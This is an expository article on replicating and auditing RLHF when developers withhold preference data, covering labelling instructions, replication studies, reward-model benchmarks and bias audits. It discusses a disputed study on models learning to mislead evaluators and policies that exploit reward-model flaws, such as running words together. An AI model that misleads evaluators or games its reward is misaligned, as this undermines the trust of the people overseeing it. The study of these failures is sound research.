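Clear instructions help labellers agree, so a developer might argue that outsiders who have the instructions don't need the labels. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers tested their guidelines on about 50 examples and rewrote the unclear parts before five people independently labelled each item. On average, all five gave different labels for only about 1% of items, and the remaining disagreements were mostly in borderline cases. This gives the developer's argument limited support, because the study used a general labelling task and five different answers is an extreme form of disagreement, which is impossible when labellers have only two options, as in a preference comparison.

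Preference labelling may have more borderline cases, because instructions often contain principles that conflict. Kindness favours the warm reply to the panicking user, for example, while brevity favours the blunt one. Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, distinguish cases where the principles agree from cases where they conflict or have no bearing on the choice. According to a summary in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a large part of their data falls into the last two categories, where the labeller has to use discretion. Labellers sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour the same answer. Buyl and colleagues infer a labeller's priorities from which principle the labeller follows when two conflict. An outsider who has only the list of principles can't do this, because it requires the labels.

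Developers can reduce this discretion by stating which principle takes priority. According to Lambert, developers and labelling companies agree on intricate instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The labelling company typically delivers the data in weekly batches, and the developer uses the first weeks to narrow its goals and methods. The developer then tends to discard more of the early data than of the later data. An outsider who had only the final instructions would not know how earlier versions differed or which batches the developer kept.

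Instructions also omit factors that nobody thought to include. Lambert notes that labellers tend to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user, which developers' written criteria usually don't cover. The opening words of an answer can also influence the choice too much. In reasoning tasks, according to Zhao and colleagues, labellers may mark down a model for going back over its steps even if doing so makes it more reliable. A developer can tell labellers not to do this only if it already knows that the behaviour is useful.

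Statistics about labellers can sometimes be more informative than their instructions. If an outsider knows that 70% of the labels came from a group that prefers A 90% of the time, but knows nothing about the other group, A's total share must be between 63% and 93%, so most labels favour A. If the known group supplied only 30% of the labels, A's share could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, and the outsider could not tell which answer most labels favour. Even in the first case, the outsider needs to know the group's preference on this particular pair of answers. Demographic statistics give the size of each group but not its preferences, and labellers may not divide by age or nationality on a given question. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American language in reward models, notes that for most reward data sets even the labellers' identities are largely undocumented.

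Documentation comes closest to replacing the labels when an AI judge made them. If the developer publishes the prompts, the answers, and the judge's exact version, settings and instructions, others can run the judge again and recover most of the labels. This does not work if humans made the labels or if the developer withholds the judge.

It is also unclear whether the instructions had their intended effect. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked whether professional labellers follow the instructions or their own values, and called for checks on whether the changes in a model match the stated goals. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still lists this as an open problem. Because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders can't measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its labellers received. OpenAI's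 published Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, but Lambert notes that outsiders don't know exactly how this translates into data collection.

Anyone with access to the finished model can still test it against the public specification. If the model fails, the labelling instructions may have differed from the specification, or the labellers may not have followed them. The reward model may also have learned something else from the labels, or the policy may have exploited errors in the reward model. If the model passes, the labels may have contributed little to that result, since demonstrations in the first stage of training can teach the same behaviour.

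## What replication attempts found

Replicators who lack a model's original training data can confirm that a training method works, but they can't learn why that particular model behaves as it does. For example, anyone can test the claim that training on labellers' choices makes people prefer a model's answers, because it should also hold for new labellers, new answers and a different starting model. Testing a claim that InstructGPT refuses certain requests because its labellers preferred refusals would require InstructGPT's own data. Even if a new model trained on new labellers' choices refused the same requests, InstructGPT's refusals could have come from the demonstrations it was trained on.

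### The summarization experiment, with its original data

OpenAI released the comparisons, the code and one set of weights from its summarization experiment, so outsiders could replicate it under unusually good conditions. Huang and colleagues chose to replicate it rather than later work partly because summaries are short and their faults are easy to spot. They fine-tuned Pythia models of three sizes on 116,722 human-written summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on 92,858 comparisons, then trained policies against those reward models. They used four random seeds at each size and published the failed runs too.

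The claim they tested was about the method. OpenAI had reported that results improve with model size, and the new reward models followed the same pattern:

| Parameters | Agreed with labellers | Lowest and highest batch | Agreed with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 50.8% and 77.1% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 58.8% and 75.7% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 63.4% and 77.1% | 76.7% |

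The random seed made little difference to overall accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points at each model size. The largest models agreed with labellers on 68.6% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, although they had been trained only on Reddit posts.

Reward model accuracy varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model did no better than chance on one batch but matched the labellers 77.1% of the time on another. The batches could differ in their instructions, labellers or the models that wrote the summaries. Each record names those models, but Huang and colleagues found little documentation of what the batches were, so they could not explain the variation.

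The labellers' confidence ratings were also puzzling. The largest reward model agreed with labellers on 76.5% of pairs rated 9 and 79.5% of pairs rated 1, but on only about 58% of those rated 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues took a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence and could not see why such choices were so predictable. The scale may instead have run from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was, with a tie in the middle. That would fit both the agreement rates and the lack of any results for a rating of 5. If so, keeping only the high ratings to remove doubtful labels would discard many of the clearest ones.

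The finished policies improved with size as well. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes both beat the 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint that OpenAI had released. No people judged these summaries. The policies tended to write longer summaries than the fine-tuned models they started from, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries more often as they got longer. The policies still beat the fine-tuned models at equal lengths, so length doesn't explain the whole improvement. But GPT-3.5 may be biased toward long summaries, and checking that would take new human judgements.

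Some runs with the smallest model failed badly. In two, the policy's divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. Huang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05, so the penalties were roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet these policies still received more reward than those in the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces, which the reward model scored highly. The data, code and settings were the same as in the successful runs, so a replicator who ran only one seed at this size might have concluded that the method doesn't work.

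OpenAI's paper says the starting weights of the reward model's last layer come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a second parameter of 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The released code uses 1/√(d + 1) instead. If d is 2,048, the two values are about 0.0005 and 0.022, which differ by a factor of 45. Huang and colleagues treat the paper's version as a typo. The formulas would agree if the paper's parameter is the variance and the code's is the standard deviation, but someone without the code would have had to guess which formula OpenAI used.

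Even with the code, Huang and colleagues had to guess at other steps. OpenAI trained its policies on a million generated summaries but had only 116,722 prompts, so they inferred that it had gone through the prompts about eight and a half times, shuffling them each time. They also suspected that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, as in an earlier project. The replication matched the reported trend, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI followed exactly these steps.

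Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes and with all four seeds, DPO's implicit reward predicted labellers' choices on the validation set less accurately than the separate reward model did, even though the two methods are equivalent in theory. An outsider who has a developer's full preference data but doesn't know which method the developer used could therefore train a model that ranks answers differently from the developer's.

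### A disputed result with public code

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, argues that standard RLHF can unintentionally make a model better at convincing people that its answers are right without making the answers right more often. The paper tested models on questions about long stories, from the QuALITY data set, and on programming problems.

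Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, began by running the original code on the story questions, because they wanted to build on the result. They reproduced the simulated part, in which the reward model's scores rose during training while the policy's accuracy fell slightly. But some of the trained policies almost always chose answer A and others almost always chose B, in about 98% of cases. The fine-tuned model that the original authors had released already chose B 88.5% of the time, before any reinforcement learning.

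This led them to read the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the model in the experiment, can take in 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the short version still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86–88% of cases it did not. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story. The policy therefore usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't check, so training could reward little besides persuasive arguments.

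Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts, in particular to make the policy reason before answering. To separate the effects of these changes, they also ran the new model and prompts on the old, shortened stories.

| Setup | Accuracy after training | Did the score rise while accuracy fell? |
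|---|---|---|
| Original | About 50%, from 52% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, shortened stories | Little better than chance | No |
| New model and prompts, full stories | 72%, from 49% | No |

(Their training curves start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%.) Chance is 50% because there are two possible answers, so the new policy had learned a good deal about the stories and the original had learned nothing.

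The missing text accounts for most of the difference in accuracy, but not for the reward hacking, if that means a rise in the reward model's score while accuracy falls. That pattern disappeared with the new model and prompts even when the stories were still cut, although the policy still learned very little. Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but their own intermediate test contradicts this if hacking is defined this way. They did not test whether the model or the prompts made the difference. Their fallback argument, that the original result is fragile if changing either one removes the effect, is more convincing.

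The original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators are short of time and can't check every answer against a long text. They added that the judges in an earlier experiment on debate hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the choice to limit information. The original authors stand by their conclusion, pointing out that they neither prompted the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software often cuts inputs short.

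The reply is a reasonable defence of truncating the story for the reward model, which stood in for a hurried evaluator who may not have read it. It is a weaker defence of truncating the story for the policy, because an evaluator's lack of time is no reason to withhold the story from the model that has to answer. If the defence is instead that truncation is common in practice, the result supports a claim about models trained on truncated inputs, which is much narrower than a claim about standard RLHF.

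In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one setting, the story questions with a general-purpose reward model. They did not repeat the original study with human evaluators, which supplied the evidence that people were misled. Each run with full stories occupied eight A100 graphics processors for about three days, and they could run only one at a time. For the programming task, they inspected the code and found that it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not train a corrected model. The public code also lacked the original fine-tuning step, so they had to write their own from the paper's description. They still think the underlying risk is plausible. Their work removes much of the support that one experiment gave to the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

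A replicator who had the paper but not the code would most likely have given the policy the whole story and found that accuracy improved. They would then have had no way to tell whether the new model, the new prompts or a flaw in the original explained the difference.

### Substitute preference data

When developers withhold their preference data, replicators can use a public data set or pay for new labels. The public sets differ in how their answer pairs were labeled as well as in subject. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on how to measure the quality of answer pairs, describes some sets in which both answers come from the same model and a reward model chooses between them. In others, the answers come from two different models, and the stronger model's answer always counts as the chosen one. These labels are based on an expectation about the models rather than a comparison of the answers, so a reward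 model trained on them may learn to recognize the stronger model's style.

The choice of data set alone has a measurable effect. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained two models with DPO on each of five public preference data sets, keeping the training settings constant. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), both of which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same public data. The averages below cover 14 benchmarks.

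| Preference data | Llama: average | Llama: following instructions | Llama: competition mathematics | Llama: coding | Qwen: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 72.5 | 12.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 71.7 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 18.8 | 61.6 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 14.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 58.1 |

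On the Llama model, TuluDPO improved instruction following by 8 points, while three of the other data sets made it slightly worse. Code-Preference-Pairs produced the largest gain in coding but barely raised the average score. The effect also depended on the starting model. Code-Preference-Pairs lowered the Llama model's score on ARC-C, a reasoning benchmark, by about 10 points but left the Qwen model's score almost unchanged. Someone who ran a developer's DPO code on a substitute public data set could therefore get a better model, a worse one or one with different strengths.

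This experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the data sets also differ in size, prompts and answers. Information-seeking questions make up about half of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer but under 40% of TuluDPO and ORPO, and 29% of ORPO is mathematics. Most of the benchmarks test skills and reveal little about tone, flattery or when to refuse, where labellers' tastes probably matter most. A model trained on substitute data could therefore match the developer's model on all 14 benchmarks and still have learned different preferences.

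Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the five data sets, the model scored the chosen answer higher only 70–80% of the time. They see this as a sign that many labels are arbitrary or wrong. But InstructGPT's labellers agreed about as often, so a second human might not have matched the labels more often than the model did. The reward model is also small, with 8 billion parameters, and has its own biases.

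Djuhera and colleagues combined these reward scores with task type and ratings of prompt quality to select a mixture from all five data sets. Their mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and does better on the main benchmarks. They found that neither the reward scores nor the prompt ratings were enough alone. A list of the public data sets a developer used is therefore not sufficient for a replicator, because the developer's selection from them can change the result.

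Newly collected human labels avoid some of these problems. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published 7,118 comparisons that Nvidia had commissioned from Scale AI. Three to five labellers judged most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They also wrote down their reasons, so the data set has more detail about individual choices than most.

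Even so, the labellers initially agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair, removed pairs on which even these were far apart, and averaged the rest. Agreement rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 once they dropped the near-ties. In their example, four labellers give −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, still span four points, so the pair is removed. Had the labels been −3, 1, 2 and 2, the −3 would have been dropped and the pair counted as a clear win for the second answer. Some of the added agreement therefore comes from removing labels and pairs that showed disagreement, and the final data gives little guidance on contested questions.

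Wang and colleagues used the data to test whether reward models learn better from comparisons or from ratings of single answers. Earlier experiments couldn't settle this because no public data set had suitable labels of both kinds for the same answers. The reward models trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Those trained on comparisons in the usual way scored 91.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised this to 92.7, so the format of the labels mattered little as long as training used all the information in them. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons, with a final adjustment to the weights, gave 94.1.

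Policies trained with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, scored very differently even though both used the same prompts and reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the starting model scored 55.7, the PPO policy 58.6 and the REINFORCE policy 85.0. Three versions of DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, scored about 53. The algorithm may not explain the entire gap, because the settings also differed and the REINFORCE policy wrote longer answers. But the data and reward model together clearly did not determine the policy, and someone who had both but guessed the wrong algorithm would have got a much weaker model on this test.

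Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so some of the finished policies' behaviour comes from Meta's training rather than Nvidia's labels. The experiment is good evidence about methods for improving a tuned model. It was not an attempt to rebuild any developer's model, and it can't show that 7,118 comparisons would be enough to replace a large developer's private data.

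The source of the labels also affects which preferences a reward model learns. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data apparently includes judgements by GPT-4. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on comparisons judged by people, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those judged by GPT-4. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways too, but it fits a concern about AI-labelled substitutes such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether a training method works, but the resulting model may reflect GPT-4's preferences more than those of the people whose labels the developer withheld. Licence terms can also restrict the use of AI-written labels.

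Human-labelled data sets are not always interchangeable either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on how well reward models built on Llama-3-70B tell a great answer from a good one. The models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer data set scored at most 60%, while the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They attribute such gaps to noisy labels, but Nvidia also designed its data collection to capture this kind of distinction, so the test favours its data. A replicator who used HH-RLHF in place of a developer's private comparisons could therefore get a poor reward model even if the published method works.

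### Attempts to rebuild DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, along with smaller models trained on its outputs. It described the general method but withheld the training data and many of the settings. Within months, dozens of groups had tried to reconstruct the missing data and settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys their results.

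The smaller models were easier to reproduce. DeepSeek had made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, most apparently written by R1. Other groups collected their own problems, asked R1 to solve them, generally kept the solutions that passed a check, and fine-tuned Qwen models on those. The table gives the models' scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

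| Project | Training examples | Model with 32 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% | 55.5% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | Not reported |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% | Not reported |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% | 31.3% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | About 17,000 | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | Not reported |
| Open-R1 | Up to 220,000 | Not reported | 36.7% |
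| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | Not reported | 30.0% |

Two projects matched DeepSeek's larger model, one of them with about a tenth of the data, but none came close to matching the smaller one. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek built the smaller model from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, while most of the other projects started from a general version. But Open-R1 also started from a mathematical version and still fell 19 points short. Without DeepSeek's data and training settings, nobody can tell how much each contributes to that gap.

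The scores warrant some caution. The contest has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or less between the larger models are not meaningful. Each group also reported its own results. Of the projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and one other described removing popular test questions from their training data. The Light-R1 team found that several of the public data sets contained problems from another benchmark, MATH500.

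These projects also depended on the finished R1 model for their data. They tested whether R1's solutions can teach a smaller model to reason. They did not test whether DeepSeek accurately described how it trained R1, because the new models learned from the solutions of a model already trained on DeepSeek's private data.

Experiments with reinforcement learning came closer to testing DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning alone, applied to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, reached 47% on the same contest. *DAPO* (2025), a project from the Chinese company ByteDance, applied GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek said it had used, to the same base model and reached only 30%. The team then raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used, by adding several techniques, such as changing how training treats overlong answers and replacing problems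 that gave no learning signal. ByteDance trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten so that every answer is a whole number that a program can easily check.

The result supports the claim about the method, since a base model did learn to reason from a programmed reward. It also shows that knowing which algorithm DeepSeek used was not enough to reproduce its published score. The score of 50% doesn't establish how DeepSeek reached its own score, because the company could have used similar techniques, different ones or better problems.

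Rebuilding R1's mathematical ability was much easier than rebuilding a set of human preferences would be. The missing material consisted largely of problems with known answers. Anyone can collect more of these, and the correct answers don't depend on who checks them. A new group of labellers, however, may disagree with the old one about which reply is kinder or clearer. The reinforcement-learning projects that Zhang and colleagues compare all used programmed rewards for correct answers, sometimes with others for format or length. About a quarter of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were non-reasoning tasks such as writing and role-play, which almost all of the other projects left out. Their scores therefore don't show whether they reproduced R1's writing style or conversational behaviour.

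## Auditing a reward model whose weights are public

Anyone who has a reward model's weights can give it a prompt and an answer and see the score. Auditors can therefore study the model the developer trained, without finding a substitute for the withheld data as people reproducing the model must. But without the training data, auditors can measure what the reward model favours much more easily than they can explain why.

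### Agreement with reference answers

The simplest audit checks how often the reward model agrees with a reference label. The auditor scores two answers to the same prompt separately and counts a win if the answer the label prefers scores higher. The share of wins is the model's accuracy, and random scores would give 50%.

Researchers used to take the reference labels from existing preference data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement among labellers limits accuracy on such test sets to about 60–70%. The paper's benchmark, also called RewardBench, instead uses pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check. In the coding pairs, for example, one program works and the other has a bug. In some of the harder pairs, the rejected answer looks good but responds to a slightly different prompt.

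When the benchmark launched in March 2024, the leading model, Starling-RM-34B, averaged 81.5%, including results on some of the older test sets. Averages like this can hide serious weaknesses. UltraRM-13B was right on 96.1% of ordinary chat pairs but only 45.8% of safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. Average scores then rose quickly, reaching 94.1% for the best HelpSteer2-Preference model.

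*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The last column shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the paper's rankings with an average of 84.1.

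| Part | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program checks | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It gives the right result, which the researchers checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the other three comply with | 96.7 |
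| Focus | 495 | It responds to the actual prompt, not an altered version | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The ties part has its own scoring. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and by a wider gap than those among the correct colours. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would train the policy to favour red for no good reason.

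Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. Some general-purpose chat models also did well when Malik and colleagues prompted them to act as judges, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scoring 76.5. These results date from June 2025, so newer models may score higher. Researchers still used the benchmark a year later, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

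### Whether a high score predicts a better policy

A benchmark is more useful to an auditor if it predicts how a policy trained against the reward model will behave. Malik and colleagues first tested a simpler use of reward models. For each test question, a language model wrote 16 answers, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Across the reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

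The benchmark was a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Among reward models closely related to the policy, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some higher-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different language model than the policy or learned from different kinds of prompts. The benchmark is probably a better guide to picking answers because both use a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training can move towards answers that the reward model overrates.

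Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, tested which measures of a reward model predict human votes on the language model trained with it. They had nine reward models choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices. They then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots.

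The best predictor was the reward model's accuracy on pairs that people had already judged, especially in its weakest category of prompts. Accuracy in that category had a correlation of 0.80 with the policies' ratings. Frick and colleagues suggest that the weakest category matters because a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is unreliable. With only nine reward models, though, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96.

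*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper on the same experiment, reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was still fifth on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, produced a policy rated 1173, while the untrained copy of Llama was rated 1178. The difference is within the margin of error, so training against this reward model brought no measurable improvement.

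### Hidden training data weakens a benchmark

One possible reason for such results is that developers trained or tuned their reward models on material similar to the test. Suppose 20% of the test pairs were in a reward model's training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 75% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%. An auditor without the training data can't distinguish this model from one that gets 80% of new pairs right.

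Malik and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they scored many reward models they had trained, along with other developers' models, on both versions of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for the other developers' models, which they take as a possible sign that those developers had fitted their models to the first version. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups of models may also have differed in other ways.

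New prompts reduce the problem only until the benchmark is public. *Beyond Rubrics* describes using 500 RewardBench 2 prompts to develop a judging method and testing it on the other 1,263, which is legitimate because the paper discloses the split. If a developer used some of the prompts to develop a reward model and kept the data private, the model's score on the full benchmark would be too high, and outsiders would have no simple way to discover why. Statistical tests can help determine whether a model was trained on particular records, but they also have limits.

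### Formatting and software can change the score

Two auditors with the same weights and test data can also get different results. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post on Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a user of the RewardBench software who tested one reward model on the same data three times, changing only the batch size (the number of answers the computer processes at once). This change should make no difference, but the accuracy was 42.9% at a batch size of 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3.

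The RewardBench team found several causes. To process texts of different lengths in one batch, the software pads short ones and may cut off the ends of long ones. In at least one model, it cut off the end marker, where the score should be read. The user had also left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. One older type of model handled batches poorly, giving five identical copies of a text scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

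Once the team stopped truncating texts and changed the padding, the user's model scored between 46.5% and 47.9% across the batch sizes they tried. With the correct template, it scored between 45.2% and 46.1%. The model was sensitive to small numerical errors because its average scores for chosen and rejected answers were only about 0.16 apart. A stronger reward model, with an average gap of 2.6, still varied from 76.4% to 77.6%, a difference of 11 pairs out of 985.

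Interconnects calls an error of 1–3% unavoidable on most results of this kind. Several neighbouring models in the RewardBench 2 rankings are less than a point apart, so their order means little. Auditors who want others to be able to check their work should publish the template, padding and truncation settings, batch size and software versions.

### Paired tests for bias

A reward model could also score fairly well on agreement tests for a bad reason, such as rewarding length, without recognizing which answers are correct. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It agreed with people on 59.8% of comparisons on hard prompts, more than Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%) or Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56.6%). But on tasks with checkable answers, its average accuracy was only 46%, and on one coding test it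 was 31%.

A paired test measures such a bias directly. The auditor makes two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, scores both under the same prompt and subtracts one score from the other.

Suppose an auditor has 400 prompts, each with a good answer, and lengthens each answer by adding a sentence that repeats one of its points. For example, the warm reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation might tell them twice that panic is normal. The longer versions score 0.30 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented numbers). The standard error of the average is 1.5/√400, or 0.075, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, and the preference for padding is very unlikely to be due to chance.

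The size of the lead also matters. For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, a lead of 0.30 means a predicted 57% chance that a labeller prefers the padded answer. At the exact optimum, training on even this small lead would multiply the odds of the padded answer by 2.7 if β is 0.3 and by about 400 if β is 0.05.

The hard part is changing only one feature. Rewriting an answer in African American English can also change its tone or make it sound unnatural, so speakers of the dialect should check the pairs. Replacing one nationality with another can make an answer false. The auditor also needs control pairs, which change the wording but keep the meaning and the feature under test the same. If this rewording also moves scores by 0.30, the result shows inconsistency rather than a bias toward length. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick mention a benchmark that measures this consistency, and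 propose similar comparisons between potentially harmful and neutral texts.

To test a feature of the prompt, such as the user's gender, the auditor has to score the same two answers under each version of the prompt and compare the gaps between them, because scores under different prompts aren't comparable. If a warm reply to a panicking user scores 0.6 higher than a blunt one when the user is a man and 1.1 higher when the user is a woman, training would push the policy harder towards the warm reply for women.

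### Searching the whole vocabulary

Paired tests only find biases that the auditor thought to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. They tested ten public reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench.

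The results differed even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to violent words and slurs, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary words for groups of people. "Blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma model, and "homosexuals" was the second lowest of the Llama model's listed tokens, at −11.31.

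A low score here doesn't by itself show hostility to a group, since most words are bad answers to the question. Asking for the worst thing ever as well is a useful check. If a word scores very low on both questions, the reward model may be penalizing any mention of it. Christian and colleagues found some evidence of this using an algorithm that swaps tokens in two- or three-token answers to lower the score. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers it found for both questions, but beside fragments of code, which may account for part of the low score.

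The search also suggested that reward models give higher scores to common words, though how strongly depends on the question. When the question asked for the best thing ever, common words scored higher in all ten models. But positive words are also more common in English, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained clear in only two models. When the question asked for the worst thing, it remained in eight.

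Raw scores can't be compared between models because their scales differ. Across the tokens the models shared, the standard deviation of the scores was about 3.5 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and less than 0.04 for ArmoRM. A difference of 0.3 would be small for the first and very large for the second. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings.

### Comparing scores with people's opinions

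An auditor can also compare a reward model's ranking with that of a group of people. Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia they rank higher. The data contained 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users on about 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

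The average tau between the users and the reward models was 0.29, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Some terms had very different ranks. Users ranked "universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th, which is consistent with the low scores for such words in the vocabulary search.

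These users are a weak standard for what people in general prefer. They volunteered, they saw pictures that the reward models weren't given, and the data can't be broken down by user. To find out whose opinions a reward model matches, an auditor would need a survey with results for each population. The auditor could then use the reward model to score each possible response to a survey question and convert the scores into predicted shares. If one of two responses scores 0.8 higher than the other, its predicted share is 69%. If 70% of people in one country and 40% in another chose that response, the reward model is closer to the first country on this question, though that wouldn't establish that the labellers came from there.

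### Where a bias comes from

If a reward model gives higher scores to words about family than to words about success, the tests above cannot distinguish between three possible explanations. The labellers may have cared more about family, the better-written answers in their comparisons may have happened to mention family more often, or the language model that the developer turned into a reward model may already have had this leaning.

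Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first re-examined the ten public reward models using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positively worded prompts, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for negatively worded prompts, as expected if the difference reflects values and not just how familiar the words are.

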